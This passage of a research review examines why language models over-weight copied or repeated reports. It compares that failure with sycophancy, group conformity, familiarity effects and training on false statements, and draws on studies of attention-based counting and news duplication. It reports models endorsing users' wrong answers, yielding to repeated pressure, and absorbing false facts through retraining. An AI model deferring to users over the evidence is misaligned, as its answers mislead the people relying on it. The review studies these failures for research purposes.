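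Researchers often have to rely on stated confidence because many commercial services do not reveal answer probabilities. *From Debate to Decision* gives this as its reason for asking agents to write out their probabilities. When its software cannot read an agent's reply, it gives every option the same probability, so a formatting error looks like complete uncertainty. Shao and colleagues replaced unreadable answers with the starting probability, though this affected only 11 of 57,600 answers among their four main models.

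The share of claims a model accepts is a third measure, but it does not show how confident the model was in each one. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, the share Gemini Pro accepted rose from 11% after one report to 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Copies clearly made the model more likely to answer "true", but that answer could mean 60% confidence or 99%.

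A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong when it reads many real documents. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes a forecasting question about whether total commitments to an offering exceeded $1.8 billion. A single agent given all the evidence, more than 20 documents, put the probability at 0.95. The correct answer was no. One document gave the exact total, $1.39 billion, but many others described massive oversubscription.

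A group of agents, each shown only part of the evidence, answered the same question. One that saw mainly the stories of oversubscription gave a probability of 0.86, then lowered it to 0.11 after the others cited the exact total. The single agent had that total in its input all along, so it did not lack information. According to the paper, the dominant story outweighed one number among many pages.

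This is a single case, chosen to illustrate an argument for dividing up the evidence, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It is also an odd example of over-counting, because an exact total of $1.39 billion would settle the question even if twenty journalists had each established separately that demand was enormous. The agent's main mistake was to give more weight to the number of documents than to how directly each one answered the question, which would have been a mistake whether or not the stories shared a source.

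Shao and colleagues point out that measuring the problem in ordinary use requires only the true answers, not a known correct probability for each question. An experimenter can ask a model the same questions in two ways, such as with and without an instruction, and compare the average squared error against the true answers. The unavoidable error is the same both times, so subtracting one average from the other leaves only the difference in the model's own error. The same comparison would work for giving the model one document versus ten reprints of it.

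Such a test needs more questions than the artificial one, because chance affects which claims turn out to be true. Suppose the correct probability is always 0.65, and reprints raise a model's confidence from 0.65 to 0.86. Shao and colleagues' formula for the noise implies that a 95% interval for the difference would typically just exclude zero with about 80 separate questions, and that detecting the error reliably would take about twice as many. Detecting smaller shifts in confidence would take far more.

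## Experiments on sycophancy and group pressure: is over-counting the same failure?

Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted in a task that had no user to please or group to conform to. Over-counting can therefore occur without sycophancy or conformity, but all three may still share a cause. For example, a model that learned in training to agree with users might have learned to agree with whatever text it reads.

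Each of the three explanations predicts that a different thing will change a model's answer: the user's belief, the number of speakers, or the number of reports, regardless of who supplies them. The table shows what each explanation predicts when an experimenter changes one thing and adds no real evidence.

| Change to the prompt | Sycophancy | Conformity | Over-counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the claim instead of a stranger | Answer shifts | No shift | No shift |
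| Two speakers instead of one put their names to a single report | No shift | Answer shifts | No shift |
| One speaker supplies two copies of a report instead of one | No shift | No shift | Answer shifts |

Two experiments described earlier suggest different answers. In the models that Schuster and colleagues tested, adding a second copy of a table under the same name had far more effect than adding a second name above a single copy, which looks like over-counting. But in the test by Metales and colleagues, copies persuaded Llama 3.2 only when they carried different outlets' names, which looks more like conformity.

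### When a user repeats a claim

Much of the research on sycophancy tests one statement at a time. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy across commercial assistants in 2023 and traced it partly to human raters' judgements, which rewarded agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and co-authors (2025) in which a single sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to endorse wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

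If the user then repeats the claim, both sycophancy and over-counting predict a larger shift, because the user has shown a firmer belief and supplied another report. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) kept pressing 17 models and recorded how soon each gave in and how often it changed sides. Larger models and models trained to reason resisted better. Alignment tuning, which trains a model to follow human instructions and preferences, made sycophancy worse.

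Long conversations of this kind are seldom pure repetition. In *SPINE* (2026), conversations run for up to 25 turns and each challenge is a response to the model's previous reply, so a later turn can bring a new argument.

Repeated pressure doesn't always work better than a single attempt. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the two in five models that handle both images and text. When the user simply stated a wrong answer, the models adopted it 57.91% of the time after one turn and 51.69% under repeated pressure. The study also measured how often the models' reasoning gave way, averaged over several kinds of pressure. Under repeated pressure, that rate fell from 37.13% to 10.85% in Grok-4.2-Reasoning and slightly in Mistral-Small-4, but did not fall in the other three. A model that treated each assertion as a new report should have moved further toward the wrong answer with each repetition.

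One possible reason is that a longer conversation also contains the model's own earlier answers. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, had Qwen3.5-27B answer multiple-choice questions, then pasted its reasoning and answer back into the prompt before a note that named a wrong option. When the first answer had been right, the pasted text removed most of the note's effect, whether Ni presented the text as the model's own earlier turn or as another participant's solution. Pasting the text also made mistakes harder to correct, reducing the share of wrong first answers that a short correct note fixed from 80% to 23%.

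The pasted text contained only what the model had already worked out, so it was nearly a copy, and who had supposedly written it made little difference. That fits over-counting better than sycophancy. However, the text may have helped only because the model no longer had to work out the answer with the false note in view.

Tran separated the effect of the answer a user names from the effect of the user's attitude towards the model's answer. Some follow-up messages asked the question again, agreed with the model or objected, while others named a specific answer, right or wrong. In every full-size model and dataset that Tran retained, naming the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

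Qwen2.5-7B made 81 errors that it did not correct when asked the same question again. Repeating the question further, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and asking in a fresh chat fixed none. Naming the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In a related test, one retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, but at most 12% by the main scoring method if it did not. These tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but both a user's message and a retrieved sentence seem to work mainly by giving the model an answer.

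If models changed their answers only because of approval-seeking, they should also have responded to a plain "I think that's wrong". This objection did make answers unstable, including correct ones, but it rarely led a model to correct a wrong answer.

### Whether it matters that the user is speaking

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They kept the claim the same but attributed it to different sources: the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

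The credible outside sources misled the models far more often than the user did. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. The user still had more influence than a friend or another person without credentials, so being the user matters somewhat, but less than apparent expertise.

Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models could answer questions about this instruction and do a side task in which the best choice depended on who would read the reply, so they had not simply missed it. This is good evidence that the models were not adjusting each answer to please a reader. It is weaker evidence about the role of training, since a learned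 habit of agreeing could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

Where a claim sits in the prompt can distort such comparisons. When Ni placed a bare note naming a wrong answer in the system message, which comes before the question, Qwen3.5-27B answered wrongly 10.9% of the time. Placing the same note after the answer options raised this to 21.7%. When the note included a false argument, the pattern reversed, with 67.2% wrong answers when it came before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. Moving a note between the system message and the start of the user's message, which kept it before the question, changed the rate by only a few points. If a test puts documents before the question and the user's opinion after it, researchers could therefore mistake an effect of position for an effect of the speaker.

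Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised errors by at least 10 points. Whether the authority was a professor or the session's organiser made almost no difference. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), another agent's stated track record influenced Qwen3.5-9B more than that agent's stated status did. Both results are consistent with language models responding to signs of reliability, though they may misinterpret them.

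#### Users who say that many sources agree

Some prompts only assert that others agree. Shapira and colleagues, for example, used the sentence "Multiple independent sources agree that the answer is", followed by the wrong option. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) includes "Most sources indicate that" and "Everyone I know believes" among its user messages. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) lists outside sources and social pressure among the ways a user can present an opinion.

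The model receives one report in all these cases, however many sources the user mentions. If the model treats the user as reliable, it is reasonable to give that report more weight than a bare opinion, because independent agreement would be strong evidence. The prompts also do not test whether a larger claimed number of sources persuades a model more, because Shapira and colleagues used "two", "several" and "multiple" sources as different wordings of one condition.

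### How many others agree

Psychologists have studied group size since the 1950s, when Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after other participants had deliberately given a wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the error rate was 2.8% when one other participant gave the wrong answer, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three, and that larger groups did not raise it further.

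*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment to six recent models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed how often it used each word. It then chose between two candidate words, with two unsuitable ones added as filler. In the group version, the prompt said that one, two, five or ten other participants had all chosen the word that the model chose less often on its own.

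When both words were among the model's own frequent answers, one participant raised how often the model chose the less popular word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. The average changed by less than 3 points between five and ten participants. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The participants had less influence when they chose a word that the model had never used. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points for a word close in meaning to the model's favourite, 24 for a moderately close one and zero for a distant one. The model's belief may have changed slightly even where the shift was zero. A word that starts with a probability of one in 10,000 could become ten times more likely and still not appear in 100 trials.

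These shifts may be reasonable, because other people's choices are evidence about which word fits best and the prompt gave no sign that the participants had copied one another. Claude Opus 5.5 weighed shared sources almost perfectly in Shao and colleagues' calculation task, so its 33-point shift may not come from an inability to discount copies. Each added participant brought both a new speaker and a new report, so the experiment cannot separate conformity from over-counting.

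*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) comes somewhat closer to separating them. It varied the size of the majority among six other agents and, separately, the number of earlier discussion rounds. On one measure, conformity in Llama3-70B fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three, but only to 62.7% when the earlier rounds were cut from five to one. On another measure, though, Qwen2-72B conformed more with a majority of five than with six.

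This experiment does not quite compare the effect of more speakers with that of more repetition. The agents switched from right to wrong answers, or the reverse, between the earlier rounds and the final one, so the earlier rounds gave them a track record but did not repeat the disputed claim. The number of agents was also fixed, so every agent that left the majority joined the dissenters.

Counting is a weaker explanation when results change but the number of answers shown stays fixed. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven others. With no group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt assigned the model and the seven others to "Group Blue", and 4.2% when it assigned the others to "Group Green".

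There were seven reports each time, and the colours carried no information about who was likely to be right. Averaged over three kinds of group label, one correct answer from the other group raised conformity to a wrong majority in the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4%. A model that only counted reports would have conformed less. Asking the models to reason first halved the conformity rate without group labels to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership.

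### Answers that a model already favours

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis examined how models respond to even one suggested answer. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models, with problems in arithmetic, logic, physics, genetics and other fields. Before showing a suggestion, they measured how likely the model was to give that answer without it.

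A language model that often miscalculates 4 × 28 + 15 as 137, when the answer is 127, is more likely to accept 137 from a calculator than another wrong number. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared how often the model accepted it with how often it accepted other wrong answers of a similar size. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time and the comparison answers 6.4% of the time. The two largest Llama models accepted their typical mistakes 99% of the time and the comparison answers 63% to 66% of the time.

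This preference is partly rational, because anyone who already leans towards an answer needs less evidence to accept it. Kawada and Kellis describe the effect with a formula, in which the log-odds compare the suggested answer with the correct one:

log-odds after the suggestion = w × log-odds before it + effect of the suggestion

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. In nine models it lay between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems, so the models gave their earlier leaning too little weight. If a model favours the correct answer by 4 on the log-odds scale and w is 0.5, only 2 is left to set against the suggestion. In every model, w was lower when the suggestion came from a tool than from a user. In Gemma-4-E4B, a tool's suggestion reduced w to zero.

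Tool outputs also swayed all nine models more than users' claims did on these problems, the opposite of what simple deference to users predicts. Every model was more likely to accept an answer when the user introduced it with "My calculator showed" rather than "I believe the answer is", even though both messages came from the user. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that a user's report of a tool's output moved most models nearly as much as the output itself.

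This matters when several models work together, because even models from different companies often share errors. A model is unusually likely to accept another's mistake if it tends to make the same one, even though neither has copied a document or is being sycophantic.

Suggestions can also help or harm a model depending on how well it solves the problem alone. A wrong answer close to the right one raised the model's success rate from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems it could hardly ever solve alone, but cut it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems it usually solved.

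#### Rejecting an answer and then giving it

Kawada and Kellis also tested whether models use their own checks when solving a problem. One task asked for true-or-false values that satisfied a list of logical conditions, which is hard to solve but easy to check. When asked to check a faulty solution, with room to work it out, eleven of the twelve models rejected it at least 90% of the time. When asked to solve the problem with a faulty solution in the prompt, each of the twelve gave as its answer 93% to 100% of the solutions it had rejected. The rate was 100% for Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every faulty solution.

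The models did the checks and gave the answers in separate conversations, so they did not contradict themselves within one reply. A model could also have a high rejection rate because it tends to call everything invalid. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because eleven models scored between 67% and 100% on a finer test of individual conditions, where guessing would score 50%.

The models may also have repeated the suggestion because they had no better answer. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6% of the logic problems unaided, and repeating a suggestion takes no work. In later tests on physics and molecular biology, ten of the twelve models wrote at most 33 tokens of working in a typical answer, though the limit was 4,096. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it accepted wrong answers 45% of the time when its working was shortest, compared with 21% when it was longest.

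A model could therefore include a copied claim in its answer without having judged it true. If so, experiments with judges, in which the model assesses a claim separately, may miss a failure that appears when it has to answer a question.

### One cause or several?

Sycophancy and over-counting may share a cause in training. If raters reward agreement, a model may learn to adopt answers that appear in its input. If that habit is general, it would apply to claims from users, agents and documents. Models must also learn to use retrieved documents to be useful, which could teach the same habit. Ni cites Gupta and co-authors (2026), who found that several kinds of cue rely on the same components inside a model and that reinforcement learning strengthens them.

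Shapira and colleagues provide more direct support. From the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they chose 1,000 that supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less often and kept most of their general abilities. They also responded less to experts, textbooks and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. A separate search for weights that supported updating on reliable sources found about a third of the same weights.

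This links deference to users with openness to other information, but links neither to the extra weight models give to copies. Another result from Kawada and Kellis counts against a single cause. They showed nine models the same wrong answer from a tool one, two, four or eight times. The first message shifted the log-odds by between 15 and 43. Even a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time, and is then equally likely to give any of 1,000 wrong numbers, would justify a shift of only about 11.5.

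Yet the shift from eight identical messages was between 18% smaller and 27% larger than the shift from one. If the models had counted every message in full, it would have been eight times as large. So these models trusted one report far too much but barely over-counted its copies. A general tendency to adopt answers from the input could explain why they over-trusted the single report, but something else must determine whether repeating it adds to the shift.

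A rival document may be part of the explanation, as Ross and colleagues' results suggested, and there was none here. The messages also came one after another from the same tool, which made the repetition easy to recognise. A message from a different speaker had more effect than an identical repeat, but less than it would have had without the first message.

Conformity also seems to depend on more than the number of speakers, since colour labels changed it when that number stayed the same. Sycophancy itself may have several causes. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that deference on facts shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work or with validation of a user's moral views. The evidence best fits a partly shared tendency to adopt suggested answers, and separate weaknesses in judging who is speaking and whether a report is new.

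#### Would less sycophancy mean less over-counting?

None of these experiments measured how much weight models gave copied documents before and after an intervention against sycophancy. The nearest evidence suggests that such interventions make models less responsive in general. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, and in open-weight models they also adjusted internal activity directly. Both methods reduced the influence of reliable sources along with the user's. The two reductions were correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

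The same trade-off appears when comparing models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's in 78% and the source's in 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong, so Opus also rejected useful corrections.

If a test used only copied reports, an intervention that made a model give less weight to everything it reads could look like a fix for over-counting. Suppose a model treats three copies of a 65% reliable report as three independent reports and answers 0.865. Halving the weight it gives to every report lowers its answer to 0.72, much closer to the correct 0.65. But the model will also answer 0.72 when the three reports really are independent and the correct answer is 0.865.

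#### The missing test

No experiment described here varies the type of source, the number of reports and whether the reports are independent all at once. A test that did could use invented facts, even starting odds and reports that are each 65% reliable. The same reports would come from a user, retrieved pages or other agents. Each type of source would provide one report, three copies of one report or three independent reports, and the prompt would state whether the reports were copied or independent. The copies would appear under either one name or three.

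In half of the cases, the user would also say they doubted the claim they were passing on, which would separate what the user believes from what they report. The correct answer would depend only on the number of independent reports, whoever supplied them. A sycophantic model's answers would follow the user's stated belief. A conforming model's answers would rise with the number of names, and an over-counting model's answers would rise with the number of copies, even if every copy had the same name on it. Running the same cases with and without an anti-sycophancy prompt would show whether the prompt makes the model give less weight only to copies or to every report.

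## Explanations from inside the model: attention, familiarity and training

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred the causes of over-counting from models' answers. With open-weight models, they can also examine the calculations behind an answer. One of these calculations, attention, makes a model sensitive to how often something appears in its input.

### How attention could register the number of reports

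Most language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and revise these vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head scores every token it can draw on. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The head's output is an average of the tokens' contents, using these weights.

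Suppose a prompt contains n identical reports in favour of one answer, each with score a, and m reports in favour of another, each with score b. If each report counts as a single token, one of the identical reports receives a weight of e^a/(n·e^a + m·e^b). Together, the n reports receive

share = n·e^a/(n·e^a + m·e^b)

With equal scores, the share is n/(n + m), so three reports against one receive 75% of the weight and ten against one receive 91%. The log-odds of this share are ln(n/m) + (a − b), so tripling the copies has the same effect as raising the score of a single report by ln 3, or about 1.1.

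If the model's confidence in an answer equalled this share, it would be too high when the larger side consisted of copies, and often wrong even when the reports were independent. If the starting odds are even and each report is 65% reliable, three independent reports against one justify a probability of 0.775, close to the 75% share, but ten against one justify 0.996, well above the 91% share.

The formula does not make over-counting inevitable. If earlier layers detected that three reports were copies and lowered each one's score by 1.1, the three together would receive about as much weight as a single report.

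### What a single head cannot count

When every report supports the same answer, m is 0 and the share is 1, whether there is one report or ten. The average of ten identical vectors is the same as any one of them, so the head's output doesn't depend on the number of reports. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) describes the same problem with pictures. If one picture shows a cat and a second consists of two copies of the first, side by side, attention gives the same average for both.

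Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove more generally that a transformer cannot count tokens if it has no positional information and no causal mask. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Without either feature, a model cannot distinguish the sequence 10 from 1100, because half of each is ones. Ordinary language models have both positional information and a causal mask, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

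An attention head can convey the number of reports if the prompt contains a fixed token to compare them with. Many models put a special token at the start of every text. If this token has the same attention score as each report, it receives half the weight when there is one report, a quarter when there are three and an eleventh when there are ten. A later layer can recover the number from that fraction. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) found this method in small models trained to count letters. The weight on the start token represented the count, and without such a token, softmax removed the signal this method needs.

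A model can also use position to count identical tokens. If n of them share the attention weight equally and only one carries a distinctive positional mark, the mark reaches the output at 1/n of its strength. A later layer must then convert 1/n into n. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows that the layer's width must grow in proportion to the length of the text to do this exactly. The paper also finds that counting becomes harder when a model has more distinct tokens than numbers in each vector, because the tokens' vectors then overlap and the count of one token picks up noise from the others.

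These limits concern exact totals in long texts, but over-counting requires only a rough comparison of how many reports each side has. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) shows how a transformer can compare two counts after attention turns both into fractions of the text. The fractions have the same denominator, so a later layer can compare them without computing either total. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can also express much more complicated comparisons.

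Barbero and colleagues also describe a failure caused by rounding. They gave Gemma 7B a row of ones and the same row with an extra one. When the rows were about 50 digits long, the final vectors for the two were nearly indistinguishable. Putting commas between the digits kept the vectors apart in a copying task. This failure probably has little to do with over-counting, since headlines and outlet names break up the reports in a prompt and there are rarely 50 reports.

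### Comparing the formula with what models do

The formula simplifies a great deal. A real report has hundreds of tokens with different scores, a model has many heads in many layers, and the final probability need not equal any head's share of attention. If the two were equal, going from one copy to four could raise the probability of an answer by at most 33 percentage points, from one third to two thirds. Liu and colleagues measured a rise of 52 points with four copies in one model, so other parts of the model must have amplified the difference or added to it.

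The explanation still fits some of the behaviour. In Ross and colleagues' tests, no document supported a rival answer, so the share would stay at 1 however many reports agreed. That would explain why copies did not help the models. A constant share would also explain why eight identical tool messages moved Kawada and Kellis's models little more than one message did.

The fact-checking experiment by Metales and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Its prompts contained no rival report either, yet Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted claims far more often with three copies than with one. The start token or the instructions could have been the fixed point of comparison, but then ten copies should have received even more weight than three. Instead, phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten. The models' scores may also have depended on the outlets' names or on how suspicious the repetition looked. But if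 the scores can be adjusted freely enough, the formula could fit almost any result and would explain very little.

### Looking inside the models

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models count records scattered through a long text, comparing models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first. In texts of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of the immediate answers was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all the lengths and counts tested. Models that answer immediately can therefore count a few reports well enough for the number to affect their answers.

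When Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B answer immediately, certain attention heads spread their weight over most of the records at once, rather like the head in the formula. Shan and colleagues switched these heads off, and the count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0% and 6.0%. This is causal evidence that the heads affect the count, because the researchers intervened on them directly.

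Correlations are not enough to show how a model reaches its answer, because information can be present in a model without the model using it in the form a correlation suggests. The same researchers found that a simple statistical fit could predict, from the model's internal state at each record, how many records had appeared so far. The fit explained 91% of the variation in Qwen and 83% in Gemma. But when they pushed the state in the direction that the fit associated with a higher or lower count, the answer did not reliably follow. They ran that test on only ten prompts per model.

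The models that reasoned before answering listed the records one by one and took their final count from that list. Shan and colleagues kept the finished list but erased the model's internal representations of the original records, and accuracy did not change. When they erased the representations of the list instead, accuracy fell from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma.

If reasoning models treat news reports in the same way, what they write down about each report could determine how they count it. A model that wrote "three reprints of one AP story" would reach a different total from one that listed three newspapers. Better counting would not help the second model, because it would be counting newspapers instead of original stories. This is an inference from a task in which every record was supposed to count.

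*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) examined prompts that contradicted a fact the model had learned in training. In GPT-2 small, a few attention heads in the later layers contributed most to the outcome, and those favouring the learned fact reduced support for the competing word. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) varied the number of examples in a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of the examples followed an S-shaped curve as their number grew, and adding a chosen vector to the model's internal state shifted that curve. The response to a given number of examples can therefore be changed from inside the model, but this doesn't show how the model would treat a copied example.

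None of these studies compares copied reports with independent ones. Attention is sensitive to number because of how it is defined, and Shan and colleagues have measured how much particular heads contribute to counting. The same heads might cause over-counting, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it by finding heads that respond to an extra copy, switching them off, and checking whether copies no longer affect the model while independent reports still do.

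Even a positive result would need repeating on different prompts. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that replacing an internal state shows a causal contribution only in the setup tested. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) found attention heads that passed several common tests on one prompt, but their computation did not transfer cleanly to another.

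### Familiarity as a rival explanation

Naphade's comparison with the illusory truth effect suggests another explanation. Psychologists usually say the effect occurs because repeated statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for truth. Repetition can also make people like something more or think it more important, which is known as the mere exposure effect. If models respond to repetition in a similar way, a copy of a source might make them more likely to accept its claim even if they don't treat the copy as a second source.

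Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four small models with a simulated social media feed. Each model read five batches of four posts and could comment on, reshare or ignore each one. One post appeared in every batch. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The experiment used 100 statements and produced 336,000 ratings.

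The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues describe a different pattern in each of four models. Only Gemma showed a clear illusory truth effect, with repetition raising its truth ratings more than any of its other ratings. Qwen's truth ratings rose as much as Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more, which looks like a mere exposure effect. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. Griffin and colleagues had earlier found that repetition affected only truth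 ratings in an older OpenAI model, a result that does not hold for language models in general.

The experiment compared statements a model had seen five times with statements it had never seen. A single reading might have raised the ratings just as much, so the experiment cannot show how much repetition added. The models had also responded to the repeated post before rating it, and a model that had reshared a post several times might rate it as true to stay consistent with its own replies. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

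Familiarity also cannot explain why copies persuaded Llama 3.2 only when they appeared under different outlets' names, or why Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred reworded reports to identical ones, which should be more familiar. It may still contribute in other models. Bouleimen and colleagues measured ratings but did not look inside the models, so their results don't show whether ease of processing caused the rise in Gemma's ratings.

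### Repetition in training data

A claim can also be repeated many times in a model's training text, before anyone prompts the model. Developers sometimes update a finished model by training it further on new text, which is called continual pre-training. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) did this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using many differently worded statements about 52 subjects. Some statements gave the right answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and others gave a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille.

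When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% in every model. The share of unclear answers changed little, so the models mostly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than just becoming less certain. The change often came abruptly after a long stable period. When all the statements were false, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens of training.

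Churina and colleagues then read off the top-ranked answer at each layer of the models and found that the false answers came out ahead mainly in the late layers. This finding is a correlation. They also replaced a retrained model's internal state at the end of a question with the state from a clean model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, so the altered states helped cause the errors.

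The experiment varied the proportion of false statements but did not compare copies with independent reports. A simulation by Metales and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of repetition. They trained a small model on a stream of reports in which each copied lie appeared eleven times. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it learned from every report and 83% when it learned from only the first, a difference that could be due to chance. But the training procedure replayed earlier claims, so the model could have trained on a lie repeatedly even when it learned from only the first report.

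Repetition in training works differently from repetition in a prompt. A model is trained to predict text, so it should learn to give a sentence that appears in ten newspapers a higher probability than one that appears in a single newspaper, even if all ten copied the same mistake. The copies may also be thousands of training steps apart, so the model cannot compare them side by side. The effect of the repetition remains in the model's weights and can influence its answers to many users.

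Copies in a prompt do not change the model's weights, and the model can compare them with one another and with any information about their origin. A model could therefore absorb a false story from its many reprints in training and still count the reprints in a prompt correctly. It could also over-count three reports in a prompt about an invented person whom no training text had mentioned.

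## Copies in real inputs and the behaviour of deployed search assistants

In the experiments so far, researchers made most of the copies themselves. How much over-counting matters in practice depends on how often copies appear in ordinary inputs and how search assistants handle them.

### Copies in the news

To measure copying in the news, Metales and colleagues randomly sampled 200,000 English-language articles from CC-News, a public archive. The articles came from 6,877 outlets and dated from 2017 to 2019. They split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words, then linked two articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of the pair's distinct runs appeared in both.

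The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy elsewhere. Most of the 12,243 groups it found contained only two outlets, but 835 contained six or more. Lowering the threshold from 60% to 50% increased the overall share only to 19.9%, and raising it to 70% reduced the share only to 17.4%.

The true share is probably higher, because the sample held about 28% of the archive and the program could link an article only to copies that were also in the sample. An article with one copy elsewhere in the archive therefore had about a 28% chance of being linked, while one with five copies had about an 81% chance.

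To find out why the articles matched, Metales and colleagues labelled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets ran the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Both outlets belong to one owner and share content | 40 |
| Both outlets licensed the same column or broadcast material | 22 |
| Both outlets reproduced the same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
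| False match | 27 |

All 27 false matches came from text such as login pages and paywall notices. When the researchers removed lines that appeared in many articles, the share of matches that were correct rose from 82% to 97%, and the program still linked 18.9% of the articles. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether the articles in each pair shared a source.

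Wire stories account for only about a third of the pairs. Readers who rely on agency credits to spot copies can miss some, because newspapers with the same owner can share a story that carries no such credit.

The program detects copies by their wording alone. It caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as newspapers edit wire copy, by removing the credit and cutting the end. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, it caught none of the 600 rewrites.

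Journalists also reword their sources. Metales and colleagues selected 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event but had little wording in common. The two researchers who labelled them agreed that 100 pairs were independent reports and that in 63 pairs both articles came from the same source. The wording program would have missed all 63, and a second program, which compares names and quotations, detected only 11. The researchers chose these pairs for a test, so the proportion does not apply to news in general, but the results show that a search can return two articles that share a source even though their wording and the names in them differ.

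The articles also predate the spread of language models that can reword a story in seconds. If publishers now use these models to reword copied stories, a count based on wording will miss more of the copying than it did in 2019.

### Repetition within one document

Copies can also come from a single document. An annual report may give the same profit figure in a table, a chart and the summary, and a search system that divides documents into passages can pass all three to the model.

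Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two existing sets of questions about long documents, where the location of each answer was already marked. For 19.5% of 154 questions in the first set, they found another place that gave the same value for the same thing. In the second set, each question came with 15 passages and images selected for relevance. For 28.1% of 196 questions, at least one item outside the marked answer supplied a required fact on its own.

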